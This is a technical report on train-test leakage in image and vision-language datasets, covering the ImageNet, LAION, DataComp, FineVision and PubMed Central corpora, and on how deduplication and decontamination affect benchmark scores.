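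Kisel and colleagues removed the 797 images from the validation set and rescored two models. Zero-shot OpenCLIP, which never learned ImageNet's labels, rose from 84.61% to 85.27%, and EfficientNetV2, a classifier trained on ImageNet, rose from 85.56% to 86.51%. These changes imply that OpenCLIP had classified about 44% of the removed images correctly and EfficientNetV2 about 27%. OpenCLIP could not have memorized ImageNet's conflicting training labels, so its low score on the removed images must come mostly from ambiguous pictures and labels. It may have seen some of the pictures on the web with other captions, so it is an imperfect control.

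In the Osaka tests, near-duplicates raised ResNet-50's overall score by about 0.2 points because most of them had the same label in both splits, while exact copies lowered it by about 0.8. The model correctly classified about 91% of the near-duplicates, against 81% of the unmatched images. In total, leakage made the model look 0.63 points worse than it was. A leakage rate therefore does not show whether a score is too high or too low unless one also knows which labels leaked.

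The positive part of that effect depends on how near-duplicates are detected. Kisel and colleagues checked candidate pairs by hand and found 269 validation images with near-duplicates in the training split, compared with about 890 in the Osaka count. When they removed the 269, EfficientNetV2's score rose by 0.03 points, though it should have fallen if those near-duplicates had been helping the model.

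### Did exposure cause the higher zero-shot scores?

Ramos and colleagues conclude that models memorize both identical and near-identical images. The retraining experiment supports this for supervised classifiers, at least for exact copies. The evidence is weaker for OpenCLIP and LAION, because the model's score on the random control subset, 54.84%, does not show whether the matched images are simply easier than average.

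If the 271 exact copies are among the 2,281 matched images, as the researchers' counts for the supervised test suggest, accuracy was about 69% on the remaining 2,010 near-identical images and 60% on the exact copies. Training on the same picture should help at least as much as training on a similar one, so the near-identical images are probably easier for some other reason, perhaps because they show common products or landmarks that many people have photographed in the same way. In ImageNet's "planetarium" class, for example, 34 of the 50 validation images show one building in Buenos Aires, which a model trained on web images could learn to name from any photograph of it.

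Exposure may still have helped the model. The exact copies may be harder than average, as they were within ImageNet, in which case a 6-point gap would understate the benefit. Retraining without the matches would show its size, and other researchers have tried this.

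## Removing test-like images from web data and training again

Test images that match training images may be easier than the rest. To control for this, researchers remove the test-like images from the training corpus, retrain the model from scratch and score it on the same test. Because the test images don't change, their difficulty can't explain a change in the score.

A retrained model's score can also change because its corpus is smaller, which usually makes the model weaker, or because two training runs on the same data give slightly different scores. The experiment therefore needs control models trained on corpora from which researchers removed equally many images at random or for some other reason. That takes many runs, and training even a small CLIP model takes several days on eight high-end GPUs. To reduce the computation, University of Tübingen researchers who ran such experiments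 on LAION-400M first removed its repeated images, which cut the corpus roughly in half.

### How much of LAION is repetition

They used the method that Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023) had tested in *SemDeDup* on 440 million image-text pairs from LAION-2B. Abbas and colleagues sorted the images' CLIP embeddings into 50,000 clusters, compared only images in the same cluster, and kept one image from each group of near-identical ones. Comparing every image with every other would take about 190 quadrillion comparisons, and clustering reduces that about 50,000-fold.

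About 30% of the images had a duplicate at a cosine similarity above 0.999, and half had one at 0.97. One cluster contained about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag, and another contained 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon. Many other duplicates were product photos that several online shops display with different margins or crops.

Webster and colleagues used a search that required less computation to estimate that a third of LAION-2B is duplicated. They compressed the CLIP embeddings so heavily that a machine with 32 GB of memory could search the whole corpus in several days. Three versions of the search found between 625 and 682 million duplicates, with a precision of 91% or 92%. They measured precision against the uncompressed CLIP embeddings, so these figures don't measure how often people would call two pictures copies.

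The share of repeats also depends on the similarity threshold researchers choose. Abbas and colleagues removed 37% of their corpus by counting images as duplicates at a similarity of 0.93, and half by lowering the threshold to about 0.88. At lower thresholds, they found fewer versions of one picture and more different pictures of similar things. *Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters* (2024) describes setting the threshold by hand to reduce a LAION subset to 63% of its original size and another web corpus to 80%.

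Removing 37% of the pairs by deduplication left CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet unchanged. Removing 50% lowered it by less than half a point, while removing pairs at random lowered it much more. Average accuracy on 24 other tasks rose. Each model made 32 passes over its own corpus, so the model with half the data trained for half as many steps.

A test with a fixed number of training steps had a less clear result. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) is a competition in which participants choose the data for training the same model with the same settings. With 128 million unfiltered pairs, the model scored 17.6% on ImageNet. Removing duplicates raised this to 20.0% when 86 million pairs remained and to 22.7% when 30 million remained. But the researchers kept the image that best matched its caption from each group of duplicates, so they were also selecting for good captions.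 When they first kept only the 30% of pairs whose images and captions matched best, moderate deduplication made almost no difference, and the most aggressive version lowered accuracy from about 28% to 25.2%.

Deduplication reduces copying by image generators but does not end it. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023), Stable Diffusion 2.1, which was trained on deduplicated data, almost never reproduced images from the large duplicate clusters the researchers had identified, but still reproduced some other training images.

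### Removing the images most like the test

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), the Tübingen researchers Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues could download only 377 million of LAION-400M's images because many links no longer worked. Removing duplicates left 199.8 million, a set they call LAION-200M. On six ImageNet-type test sets, CLIP trained on LAION-200M came within one point of the accuracy of CLIP trained on the full LAION-400M.

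They then measured the similarity of every training image to its nearest test image, using embeddings from a CLIP model. Accuracy clearly rose with similarity. A model trained on LAION correctly classified 35% of the ImageNet-Sketch drawings that had nothing similar in LAION (a similarity of 0.38), and up to 69% of those with a near-copy. But the drawings with near-copies might just have been easier to classify.

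The researchers removed 50, 100 or 150 million images from LAION-200M in three ways and retrained CLIP each time. Near-pruning removed the images most similar to a test set, far-pruning removed the least similar, and random pruning served as the control. Near-pruning lowered accuracy much faster than random pruning. Far-pruning hardly lowered it as long as at least 100 million images remained. CLIP reached an average accuracy of 50.71% when trained on 100 million images chosen for their closeness to the six test sets, against 50.67% when trained on all 200 million.

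The researchers tested near-pruning on MNIST and SVHN, two sets of digits that look nothing like ImageNet, to check whether it had hurt accuracy simply by removing the best images in the corpus. Near-pruning improved accuracy on these digits in several cases, so the removed images were useful for ImageNet-like tests in particular.

These experiments removed far more than copies, since 50 million images is a quarter of the corpus. The main experiment was narrower and used ImageNet's own training set as the standard for how similar training images may be to test images. For each test image, the researchers found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and removed every LAION image that was more similar than that. For example, if a sketch of a violin has a similarity of 0.6 to its nearest ImageNet training image, every LAION picture with a similarity above 0.6 to that sketch is removed,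 whether it is a copy or another violin drawing. They also added ImageNet's training images to LAION-200M, so that the nearest remaining neighbour of each test image was as similar as in ImageNet.

ImageNet-trained models do badly on drawings. If CLIP does well on them only because LAION contains close matches, its advantage should disappear once LAION is no closer to the test images than ImageNet is. The table gives the zero-shot accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION before and after the close matches were removed.

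| Test set | Training images removed for this set | Before | After removal for this set | After removal for all six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 377,340 | 68.66% | 68.62% | 68.05% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8,342,783 | 50.21% | 44.78% | 44.12% |
| ImageNet-R | 5,735,749 | 72.90% | 69.48% | 67.88% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fool a ResNet-50) | 138,852 | 23.33% | 22.99% | 22.15% |
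| ImageNetV2 | 274,325 | 59.70% | 59.84% | 58.61% |
| ObjectNet | 266,025 | 43.99% | 43.73% | 44.39% |

Scores fell by more than about a point only on the two sets of drawings and other renditions. Smaller changes mean little. For example, ObjectNet's score rose to 45.33% when the researchers removed images similar to ImageNetV2, though there was no obvious reason for this to help.

The drop on ImageNet-Sketch is also too large for copies alone to explain. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-duplicates in LAION-400M for 1,553 of the 50,889 test drawings, or 3.1%. The LAION-trained model got at most about 69% of these right. Even if the model trained after the removal had got them all wrong, accuracy would have fallen by at most about 2.1 points, but it fell by 5.4. With the higher leakage rate that OpenCLIP's developers found by hashing, 5.15%, the limit would be about 3.6 points. The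 rest of the drop must come from the loss of drawings that resemble the test drawings without being copies.

CLIP kept most of its advantage on drawings when it was retrained without the test-like images. An ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on ImageNet's validation set, about 68%, would be expected to get roughly 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, while the retrained CLIP got 44.78%. The researchers concluded that high similarity to the test images was not the main reason for CLIP's robustness, and they suggested that the size and diversity of its training data mattered more.

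The validation row is weak evidence about leakage. The experiment added ImageNet's training set to the corpus, and that set has near-duplicates of 1,336 of the 50,000 validation images, so those copies stayed in. The added set made up only 0.6% of the corpus but raised validation accuracy from 62.12% to 68.66%. Most of that gain probably came from source overlap and from the captions, which had the form "a photo of a" followed by the class name, much like the texts in a zero-shot test.

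### Removing a whole visual style

The pruned corpus still contained many drawings that were not close to any test image. A year later the same group removed drawings altogether. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sample contamination, meaning copies or near-copies of test images, from domain contamination, meaning training images in the same style as the test images but with different content. Domain contamination is a form of source overlap.

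They sorted LAION-200M into natural images, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) and ambiguous cases. One researcher labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, mainly according to whether each picture kept the fine texture of the real object. The group trained classifiers on 13,000 of these and set the thresholds so that 98% of the images assigned to a category in a validation set belonged there. This left about 64% of the corpus unassigned and produced two datasets, LAION-Natural with 57 million natural images and LAION-Rendition with 16 million renditions. Using the same classifiers, they found that renditions made up at least 6.4% of the corpus from the 2023 experiment, or about 12 million images, even after test-like images had been removed for all six test sets.

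The researchers trained new CLIP models on corpora of 57 million images each and tested them on five sets of natural images and seven sets of renditions.

| Training corpus | Average accuracy on natural images | Average accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.88% | 21.98% |
| Natural images with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.28% | 40.48% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.62% | 40.66% |

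Removing renditions from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by almost half but hardly changed accuracy on natural images. Some pictures in the rendition test sets were ordinary photographs. With these removed, the model trained on natural images scored 17.81% on renditions, and the model trained on the random sample scored 39.58%. The ratio between the accuracies of the two kinds of model stayed about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so the researchers expect the result to hold for larger ones.

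The strict sorting also excluded the ambiguous images, but that probably did not affect performance on renditions, because the second corpus in the table excludes them too and its model did as well on renditions as the one trained on the random sample. The researchers did not control which objects appear in each corpus, so LAION-Rendition may contain more of the objects in the rendition tests. That could account for some of the gain but probably not most of it, because both models recognized natural images of objects about equally well.

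The two experiments gave different results because they removed different things. In 2023 the researchers removed particular drawings, and the model could still learn to recognize drawings from millions of others. A model that has seen a photograph of a violin and many sketches of other instruments can probably recognize a sketched violin. The 2024 experiment left almost no drawings to learn from. The effect sizes aren't directly comparable because the corpora and tests differ. However, the 2023 result suggests that copies raise scores on drawings by a few points at most, and the 2024 result suggests that training on images in the same style can nearly double them.

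Whether the second effect is a problem depends on how the score is used. Someone who wants to sort clip art from the web with CLIP can rely on its accuracy on renditions, because they will use the model on the same kind of picture. But researchers had also taken that accuracy as evidence that CLIP can classify images in styles that were not in its training data, and the 2024 results contradict this. The results also largely settle the dispute over CLIP's robustness, at least for LAION-trained models. Their robustness on drawings comes mostly from training on drawings, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the model trained only on natural images was as robust as the others on ObjectNet and other sets of unaltered photographs.

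### DataComp's rule against test images

OpenAI had objected that developers can't decontaminate a corpus without knowing every future benchmark. DataComp's organizers could decontaminate theirs because they chose the benchmarks in advance. They score every model on 38 tasks, including ImageNet, COCO and Flickr30k retrieval, and they removed matches to those test sets from the common pool before releasing it. They built the pool from 16.8 billion image-text pairs downloaded using Common Crawl archives from 2014 to 2022.

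The organizers found the matches with a copy-detection model by Yokoo that had won a competition run by Facebook. They compared the model's embeddings of the images and removed a web image if its cosine similarity to any test image was above 0.604169. They chose this threshold to catch as many copies as possible without too many false matches. On the competition's data, nine in ten of the images the model flags at this threshold are real copies (a precision of 0.9), and it finds eight in ten of the copies (a recall of 0.8). CLIP's ViT-B/32 model, with its threshold set for the same precision, found only 2% of the copies. This fits the low recall that Ramos and colleagues measured when they used the same CLIP model to search LAION-400M.

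The detector flagged about 2.8% of the downloaded images, or some 470 million. This share doesn't measure how many test images had leaked. It looks surprisingly high, because the test sets contain only about 700,000 images in total, so the detector flagged nearly 700 web images per test image on average. Some pictures do occur thousands of times on the web, but false matches probably contributed as well, since precision falls when real copies are rare, and they are rarer on the web than in a copy-detection competition. False matches did DataComp little harm, as the pool still had 13.1 billion pairs after this step and the removal of unsafe content.

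DataComp's rules forbid participants to run any code on the test images, but they may use the class names and the tasks' training images to choose data. One of the organizers' baselines keeps web images that resemble ImageNet's training images. At the 128-million scale, this method gave 26.8% on ImageNet, compared with 22.6% for a basic filter that kept about as many pairs. Gadre and colleagues combined it with a filter for well-matched captions to make DataComp-1B, which has 1.4 billion pairs. A CLIP model trained on DataComp-1B scored 79.2% on ImageNet, 3.7 points more than OpenAI's model of the same type. Because DataComp removed test matches, copies probably explain little of that gain, but some of it comes from choosing training data that look like the benchmark.

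The protocol covers only the 38 tasks in the suite. The pool may contain all of another benchmark, even one published later if its makers used older photographs. Checking a new benchmark requires running the copy detector on the pool again, but the organizers distribute links and CLIP embeddings instead of the images. CLIP embeddings don't find copies well enough to replace the images, and links stop working. When Abbas and colleagues tried to download LAION-400M, they got only 233 million images.

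### Later web corpora

Metzger (2023), in *Training CLIP models on Data from Scientific Papers*, applied DataComp's detector and threshold to figures from scientific articles, which removed 0.7% of 1.1 million figures from the preprint server arXiv and 0.4% of 770,000 from PubMed Central. Most later developers have changed the method. *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a search with perceptual hashes, which its developers chose as a simple method for a very large pre-training corpus. Two images match if the positions of the ones in their 64-digit codes have a Jaccard index above 0.95. If the cut-off between one and zero is the median, as in OpenCLIP's search, every code has 32 ones, so two different codes share at most 31 of them and have an index of at most 31/33, or 0.94. The rule would then accept only identical codes, though the developers also meant it to catch crops and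 local edits.

Some large corpora are deduplicated without any search for test images at the same stage. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) describes using SSCD, another copy-detection model, to remove about 20% of the candidate images for an image generator, in order to save training time and reduce memorization. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus that combines DataComp with a re-release of LAION and other sources. Removing repeats and AI-generated pictures reduced it from about 5 billion to 3 billion images, and the developers deliberately applied no other filter at that stage. Test images in the LAION part would therefore remain unless an earlier step had removed them.

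When training data are scarce, developers may remove the overlapping images from the test set instead. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026) did this to avoid shrinking UIT-OpenViIC, the small captioned collection used to train its Vietnamese model. Of the 558 test images in KTVIC, another Vietnamese caption dataset, 401 had near-duplicates in UIT-OpenViIC and were removed. The remaining 157 were too few for a reliable score, so the developers added 1,305 images from KTVIC's training split that also had no near-duplicates in UIT-OpenViIC. Unlike DataComp's approach, this one works for benchmarks published after training, but the results can't be compared with published scores on the full test.

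*20/20 Vision Language Models* reports searching a training corpus for matches to 62 benchmarks and removing 0.19% of the corpus. Two of the benchmarks, VQAv2 and MathVista, accounted for about two thirds of the matches because common training datasets use the same image sources. VQAv2's questions are about COCO photographs, and MathVista draws on many older datasets.

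## Instruction-tuning collections that repackage the same public datasets

Web crawls pick up benchmark images by accident, but instruction-tuning collections contain them more predictably, because their makers build them from the same academic datasets that supply many benchmarks. Instruction tuning follows pre-training and trains the model on examples of a request and a good response, such as a question about a photograph and its answer. *What matters when building vision-language models?* (2024) reports that Hugging Face's Idefics2 scored 57.9 on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, with eight worked examples before instruction tuning, and 70.4 with none after it.

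### Why the collections nest

Many public question sets have answers written by people, which makes the answers accurate but keeps each set small, so developers combine sets to get enough examples. *InstructBLIP* (2023) describes an early model tuned on about a dozen public datasets. Its developers kept several other datasets out of training to test the model on unfamiliar tasks. One of these, Visual Spatial Reasoning, contains questions about the positions of objects in COCO photographs. The training data included COCO photographs with captions, so the model may have already seen some of the test photographs.

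Later collections were larger and included earlier ones. The Cauldron, which Hugging Face released with Idefics2 in 2024, puts 50 datasets into one question-and-answer format. Cambrian-7M and LLaVA-OneVision are similar, widely used collections. FineVision, also from Hugging Face, is the largest of the four and includes parts of Cambrian and LLaVA-OneVision.

Some of FineVision's other sources are collections too. Twelve of its 185 subsets come from MathV360K, a bundle of mathematics, chart and diagram questions, and FineVision also includes the original dataset for at least five of the twelve. It contains a filtered version of Vision-Flan, whose 187 tasks were built entirely from public academic datasets, according to *Does the Question Really Matter?* (2026). Another subset comes from ALLaVA, a collection in which GPT-4V wrote new questions and answers about Vision-Flan's images.

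### COCO photographs in the chain

The Cauldron includes 82,772 photographs and 443,757 questions from the training split of VQAv2, a set of questions that people wrote about COCO photographs. It joins all the questions about one photograph into a single conversation. Wiedmann and colleagues list the same two numbers for FineVision's VQAv2 subset. The counts also match for COCO-QA (46,287 photographs and 78,736 questions) and Visual7W (14,366 and 69,817), so FineVision evidently copied The Cauldron's versions of these datasets.

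FineVision also includes COCO photographs in four other subsets: descriptions of the photographs' colours (118,287 images), detailed captions written by GPT-4V (50,017), a set for reading text in the photographs (16,169), and LLaVA-Instruct-150K (157,710). Together with VQAv2 and COCO-QA, these subsets contain about 471,000 images. FineVision's image counts include repeats, since LLaVA-Instruct-150K uses only about 118,000 different photographs. If all six subsets draw on COCO's 2017 training split, which has about 118,000 photographs, the average photograph occurs about four times.

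Reusing COCO images across datasets can cause leakage because VQAv2's validation questions are about COCO's 2014 validation photographs, most of which are in the 2017 training split. A model tuned on LLaVA-Instruct-150K, which uses COCO images, may have seen many of these photographs with other questions, which is image-only leakage.

Repackaging continued after FineVision. *Instruction Mining From Images* (2026) describes sampling 5,000 images from each subset of The Cauldron, generating new instructions for them with a vision-language model, and keeping the 10,000 examples that a scoring model rated highest. Any test image in The Cauldron could end up in that dataset, paired with a new question.

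### Repeated subsets in FineVision

Wiedmann and colleagues looked for overlapping subsets, inspected them by hand and merged some of them. For example, they merged three online variants of AI2D, a set of school science diagrams with multiple-choice questions, into one subset with 4,858 images and 12,325 questions and answers. The Cauldron's version has 3,099 images and 9,708 questions. AI2D has only about 5,000 diagrams, and some of them are reserved for testing, so the merged subset must contain test diagrams unless the count of 4,858 includes many repeats.

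The merging left other repeats in place. FineVision's k12_printing subset, taken from LLaVA-OneVision, has 256,636 images and 7,465,001 answer tokens (word pieces). Its tal_ocr_eng subset, taken from the Eagle 2 collection, has 256,646 images and 7,465,207 answer tokens. These are almost certainly the same dataset under two names. A-OKVQA, another set of questions about COCO photographs, also occurs twice, with 16,539 images in one subset and 54,602 in the other. The researchers tried joining all questions about the same image into one conversation throughout the collection, but this did not improve the model.

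### The search for test images

Wiedmann and colleagues looked for leakage with SSCD, a copy-detection model that works much like the detector OpenAI built for CLIP. SSCD is also trained to spread different pictures evenly through the embedding space, so a given similarity should mean about the same thing for photographs as for charts. The researchers embedded all the images in 66 test sets from lmms-eval, a public package for running benchmarks, and flagged every training image whose cosine similarity to at least one test image was 0.95 or higher.

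The detector correctly matched photographs that had been cropped or brightened slightly. It wrongly flagged charts that shared a template and scored just above the 0.95 threshold, and it missed hand drawings that scored just below it. Raising the threshold would make it miss more drawings, and lowering it would make it flag more charts. The researchers chose 0.95 after looking at examples and did not publish the detector's precision or recall.

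The Cauldron had the largest flagged share, 3.05%, although its makers had removed matches to their evaluation sets and expected very little leakage. *Does the Question Really Matter?*, published two years later, credits The Cauldron with rigorous decontamination. That description and the 3.05% figure can both be true, because Hugging Face reported Idefics2's results on only about half a dozen benchmarks, while the search that produced the figure covered 66. False matches may also have raised the figure, because charts and tables make up about a third of The Cauldron's images, compared with about 13% of FineVision's, and the detector is known to give false alarms on charts.

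### What happened after cleaning and retraining

Wiedmann and colleagues trained a small model (460 million parameters) on each of the four collections, then removed the flagged images and trained it again. Each run took 20,000 steps, which for FineVision meant about 20 hours on 32 high-end GPUs. They scored the model on 11 benchmarks: AI2D, ChartQA, DocVQA, InfoVQA, MME, MMMU, ScienceQA, MMStar, OCRBench, TextVQA and SEED-Bench. The first five columns of the table come from the latest version of their paper. The last column is each model's original score minus its drop.

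| Collection | Images | Flagged share | Drop after cleaning | FineVision's lead before cleaning | FineVision's lead after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Cauldron | 2.0 million | 3.05% | 2.8 points | 12.7 points | 13.9 points |
| Cambrian-7M | 5.4 million | 2.29% | 3.7 points | 5.1 points | 7.2 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 2.5 million | 2.15% | 2.7 points | 14.3 points | 15.4 points |
| FineVision | 17.3 million | 1.02% | 1.6 points | | |

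The researchers concluded that leakage does not explain FineVision's advantage. The figures support this, since every lead grew after cleaning. The points are averages of scores that the researchers rescaled to 0–100 on each benchmark, so they do not correspond exactly to percentages of correct answers.

Random variation between training runs probably doesn't explain the drops. The paper reports no repeated runs, but *20/20 Vision Language Models* gives the spread over three runs of a model with about one billion parameters. On the five benchmarks the two studies share, the standard deviation was 0.3 to 1.2 points. An average over 11 benchmarks should vary less than that, and all four averages fell by at least 1.6 points.

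### Memorization or useful training data?

A drop after cleaning can mean that the model had memorized test items, or that it lost training data that would have helped it with new examples of the same kind. The detector flagged charts that share a template with a test chart, and such charts are good practice for reading others of that design. The reported drops therefore combine the two effects.

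If having seen an image raised accuracy on it by 30 points, about 12% of the test items would have to have leaked for memorization alone to explain a 3.7-point drop. The flagged share is a percentage of training images, not test items, so it cannot confirm or rule this out. Wiedmann and colleagues found that FineVision's matches were concentrated in a few subsets and benchmarks, but they published only the average drop for each collection. Separate drops for the affected and unaffected benchmarks would show whether scores fell where test images had leaked.

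The sizes of the drops also don't match the amount of exposure. All runs had the same number of steps, so the model trained on The Cauldron's 1.8 million examples saw each one more than ten times as often as the model trained on FineVision's 24.3 million. Repetition makes memorization more likely, and The Cauldron also had the highest flagged share, but the model trained on Cambrian-7M had a larger drop. Cambrian's matches may have involved more of the 11 benchmarks.

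The paper reports no control in which the researchers removed the same number of images at random. Removing 1% to 3% of the images this way, with the number of training steps unchanged, would probably have made little difference. The control would have established that the images they did remove were unusually valuable for these tests, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did for LAION. To separate the effect of copies from that of useful practice, the researchers would instead have needed to remove images from the same subsets that were similar to test images but not copies of them.

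Experiments on text models suggest that the practice effect can be large. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *soft contamination*, fine-tuned language models on reworded versions of benchmark items. Under realistic conditions, scores rose by 18 to 22 points, and by 13 to 19 points on items from the same benchmark that the models had not seen in any form. The gains usually did not carry over to related benchmarks. If vision-language models behave in the same way, much of the score they lose when their training data is cleaned comes from skill at one benchmark's type of question, rather than from memorized test answers or general ability.

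Six of the 11 benchmarks (AI2D, ChartQA, DocVQA, InfoVQA, ScienceQA and TextVQA) come from datasets that also supply training subsets to both The Cauldron and FineVision. Even after every copied test image is removed, a model tuned on either collection has trained on the same kinds of images and questions. This can help simply by teaching the model the expected form of an answer. VQAv2 answers are mostly one or two words long, and *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) reports that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra scored 77.8 on it and OpenAI's GPT-4V 77.2. MM1-3B-Chat, a far smaller model whose tuning data included a little of VQAv2, scored 82.0.

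### The released version still contains the flagged images

The FineVision paper's abstract lists decontamination against 66 benchmarks as a step in its workflow, but the public version of the collection still contains roughly 176,000 flagged images. Wiedmann and colleagues left them in because they did not regard a match as definite proof of leakage. They also published their matching program and the embeddings of the benchmark images, so users can find and remove the matches themselves. Scores from models trained without this step are best compared with the results from before cleaning.

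Their caution about false matches is reasonable, since the detector confuses some charts. But the choice leaves the decision to each developer, and someone who has read only the abstract may assume the decision has already been made.

### DatologyAI's narrower definition

For *20/20 Vision Language Models*, the data-curation company DatologyAI removed only 0.19% of the training corpus, or roughly 19,000 of about 10 million examples. The corpus was the single-image part of MAmmoTH-VL, another collection of public datasets. The flagged share was more than five times as high in FineVision and 11 to 16 times as high in the older collections.

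Much of the gap probably comes from how each group defined a match. Wiedmann and colleagues flagged any close image match. For most benchmarks, DatologyAI also required the text to match, so it kept test photographs that came with different questions. Such cases should be common in collections that contain many question sets about the same photographs.

The image half of the rule requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 between DINOv2 embeddings, which is not the same test as FineVision's 0.95 between SSCD embeddings. For the text half, DatologyAI joined each test question to its answer and divided the result into overlapping runs of four words. It then computed the containment of these runs in the training text:

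text containment = runs of the test item that also occur in the training example / all runs of the test item

The default threshold is 0.8. Containment works better here than a symmetrical measure such as the Jaccard index, which would be lowered by the long explanations that often surround a test question in training examples. The company compared the text with every test item, not just the one with the closest image, because several questions in a benchmark such as AI2D can be about the same diagram.

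A small change in wording can make the rule miss a leaked test item. An item of twelve words has nine runs of four words, and changing one word in the middle alters four of them. Containment falls to 5/9, or 0.56, and the example stays in the corpus even if its image is an exact copy. DatologyAI lowered the text threshold for some benchmarks after checking samples of the matches with a language model, which should catch some of these cases. But MAmmoTH-VL's makers had used models to rewrite many answers at greater length, and the filter can also miss reworded answers. Given the results on reworded text, 0.19% is better read as the share of nearly verbatim leaks than as the total.

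Measured overlap can depend heavily on whether a match requires only the same image or also a similar question. *Building and better understanding vision-language models*, a Hugging Face paper, reports that at least 6.6% of the questions in MathVista, a visual mathematics benchmark, use images from the training sets of common tuning datasets. For 2.2% of MathVista's questions, the question was also identical or very similar. These are leakage rates, since they count test questions, but the flagged share of a training corpus would probably shrink similarly if both the image and the question had to match.

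The same study found that at least 6.1% of MathVista's questions ask for the age gap between two people in a picture, which a model can hardly answer unless it knows who they are. KVQA, a dataset about well-known people, contains many such questions, so training on it gives a model an advantage on MathVista even without copied images, and neither kind of filter would catch this.

Image matches alone cannot account for Idefics2's lead on MathVista, where it scored 51.6 against 36.1 for the best of the three similar models in the comparison. If 6.6% of the items had leaked, the leak could explain at most 6.6 points of that 15.5-point lead.

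Part of the remaining gap between DatologyAI and FineVision is probably because their corpora contain different mixtures of charts, documents and photographs. Their lists of benchmarks also differ. Neither group ran its filter on the other's corpus, so the contribution of each factor is unknown.

DatologyAI's paper also does not estimate how much leaked examples would have inflated its models' scores. The company removed known leaks from both its own curated corpus and the ordinary one before training, so a difference in those leaks cannot explain the average gain of 11.7 points it reported from curation on 20 benchmarks.

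## Medical image-text corpora drawn from PubMed Central

PubMed Central is a free archive of biomedical journal articles run by the US National Library of Medicine. Its Open Access Subset contains articles whose licences allow reuse. Developers of medical vision-language models use this subset heavily because hospital images are hard to release for privacy reasons, while journal figures are already public, anonymized and captioned by specialists. Because these developers draw on the same articles, their corpora overlap.

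The archive distributes each article as a package containing the PDF, an XML version of the text and the image files. The XML marks each figure and its caption, so a program can match an image to its caption by finding the figure entry that names the image file. According to Metzger, the packages hold both full-size JPEGs and thumbnail GIFs. Two developers who process the same package can therefore end up with different files for the same figure.

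### The main corpora

ROCO (Radiology Objects in Context), from 2018, has 81,825 radiology images. One classifier removed compound figures, which combine several panels under one caption, and another removed non-radiology images. MedICaT, from 2020, covers a broader range of medical figures, about three quarters of them compound.

Researchers began building much larger corpora in 2022. *BiomedCLIP* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes PMC-15M, for which a Microsoft team took every figure with a usable caption. *PMC-CLIP* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes PMC-OA, a more selective corpus (other papers also use the name "PMC-OA" for the Open Access Subset itself). Lin, Zhao and colleagues started with 12.2 million figures and kept the 381,096 (3.1%) whose captions contained a term for a diagnostic procedure and which a classifier labelled as medical. About 80% of a sample were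 compound, so they trained a detector to split figures into panels, which produced 1.65 million images.

Three teams harvested the archive again in the summer of 2024. *BIOMEDICA*'s developers at Stanford kept everything, including charts. Baghbanzadeh, Fallahpour and colleagues, in *Advancing Medical Representation Learning Through High-Quality Data*, built Open-PMC by extending the PMC-OA pipeline. *MedPMC* (2026) describes a corpus of about 11 million pairs. Its harvest ran through June 2024, according to *From Compound Figures to Medical Multi-image Reasoning* (2025). Some later corpora start from an existing corpus instead of the archive. Baghbanzadeh, Ashkezari and colleagues (2025), in *Open-PMC-18M*, started from BIOMEDICA.

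| Corpus | Source | Harvest | Size | Unit | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCO | 1.8 million articles | 2018 or earlier | 81,825 radiology images | Single-panel figure | Radiology only |
| MedICaT | 131,410 articles | 2020 or earlier | 217,060 | Whole figure | Keywords, then a medical-image classifier |
| PMC-15M | Over 3 million articles | 15 June 2022 | 15,282,336 | Whole figure | None by subject |
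| PMC-OA | 2.5 million articles | 16 September 2022 | 1.65 million | Panel | Keywords, then a medical-image classifier |
| ROCOv2 | 4.8 million article packages | 27 October 2022 | 79,789 | Single-panel figure | Radiology only, restricted licences |
| Open-PMC | Over 4 million articles | 18 June 2024 | 2.2 million | Panel | Keywords, then a medical-image classifier |
| MedPMC | 6.1 million articles | June 2024 | About 11 million | Whole figures and panels | Medical images |
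| BIOMEDICA | 6.0 million articles | July to September 2024 | 24,076,288 | Whole figure | None by subject |
| Open-PMC-18M | BIOMEDICA | Same as BIOMEDICA | 18 million | Panel | BIOMEDICA's labels, then a medical-image classifier |

The sizes add up to more than 72 million pairs, but the number of different medical figures is far smaller. *BIOMEDICA* reports that 57% of its images are plots and charts, and only 17%, or about 4 million, are clinical or microscopy images. MedPMC's composition suggests a similar number, with 3.1 million compound figures and 0.6 million single-panel ones. The other 7.3 million entries are panels cut from the compound figures, so training on all 11 million pairs uses the compound figures both whole and in pieces.

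### Which corpora contain which

ROCOv2 is the only case here with an exact count of the overlap. It kept 33,645 of ROCO's 81,825 radiology images, which is 41% of ROCO and 42% of ROCOv2. The other 48,180 were excluded because ROCOv2 was meant to distribute the images themselves, whereas ROCO consists of links and a download script, so ROCOv2 was limited to articles under the Creative Commons licences CC BY and CC BY-NC. The rest of ROCOv2 comes from datasets for ImageCLEF, an annual competition in captioning medical images.

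| Set A | Set B | Share of A in B | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCO | ROCOv2 | 41% | Licences excluded the rest |
| ROCOv2 | ROCO | 42% | ROCOv2 added other images |
| ROCO | MedICaT | At most about two thirds | MedICaT has too few single-panel figures |
| ROCO | PMC-OA | None, according to Lin and colleagues | They give no method or count |
| PMC-VQA | PMC-OA | All, counted by figure | Its questions are about PMC-OA figures |
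| Open-PMC-18M | BIOMEDICA | All, counted by figure | Its panels come from BIOMEDICA figures |
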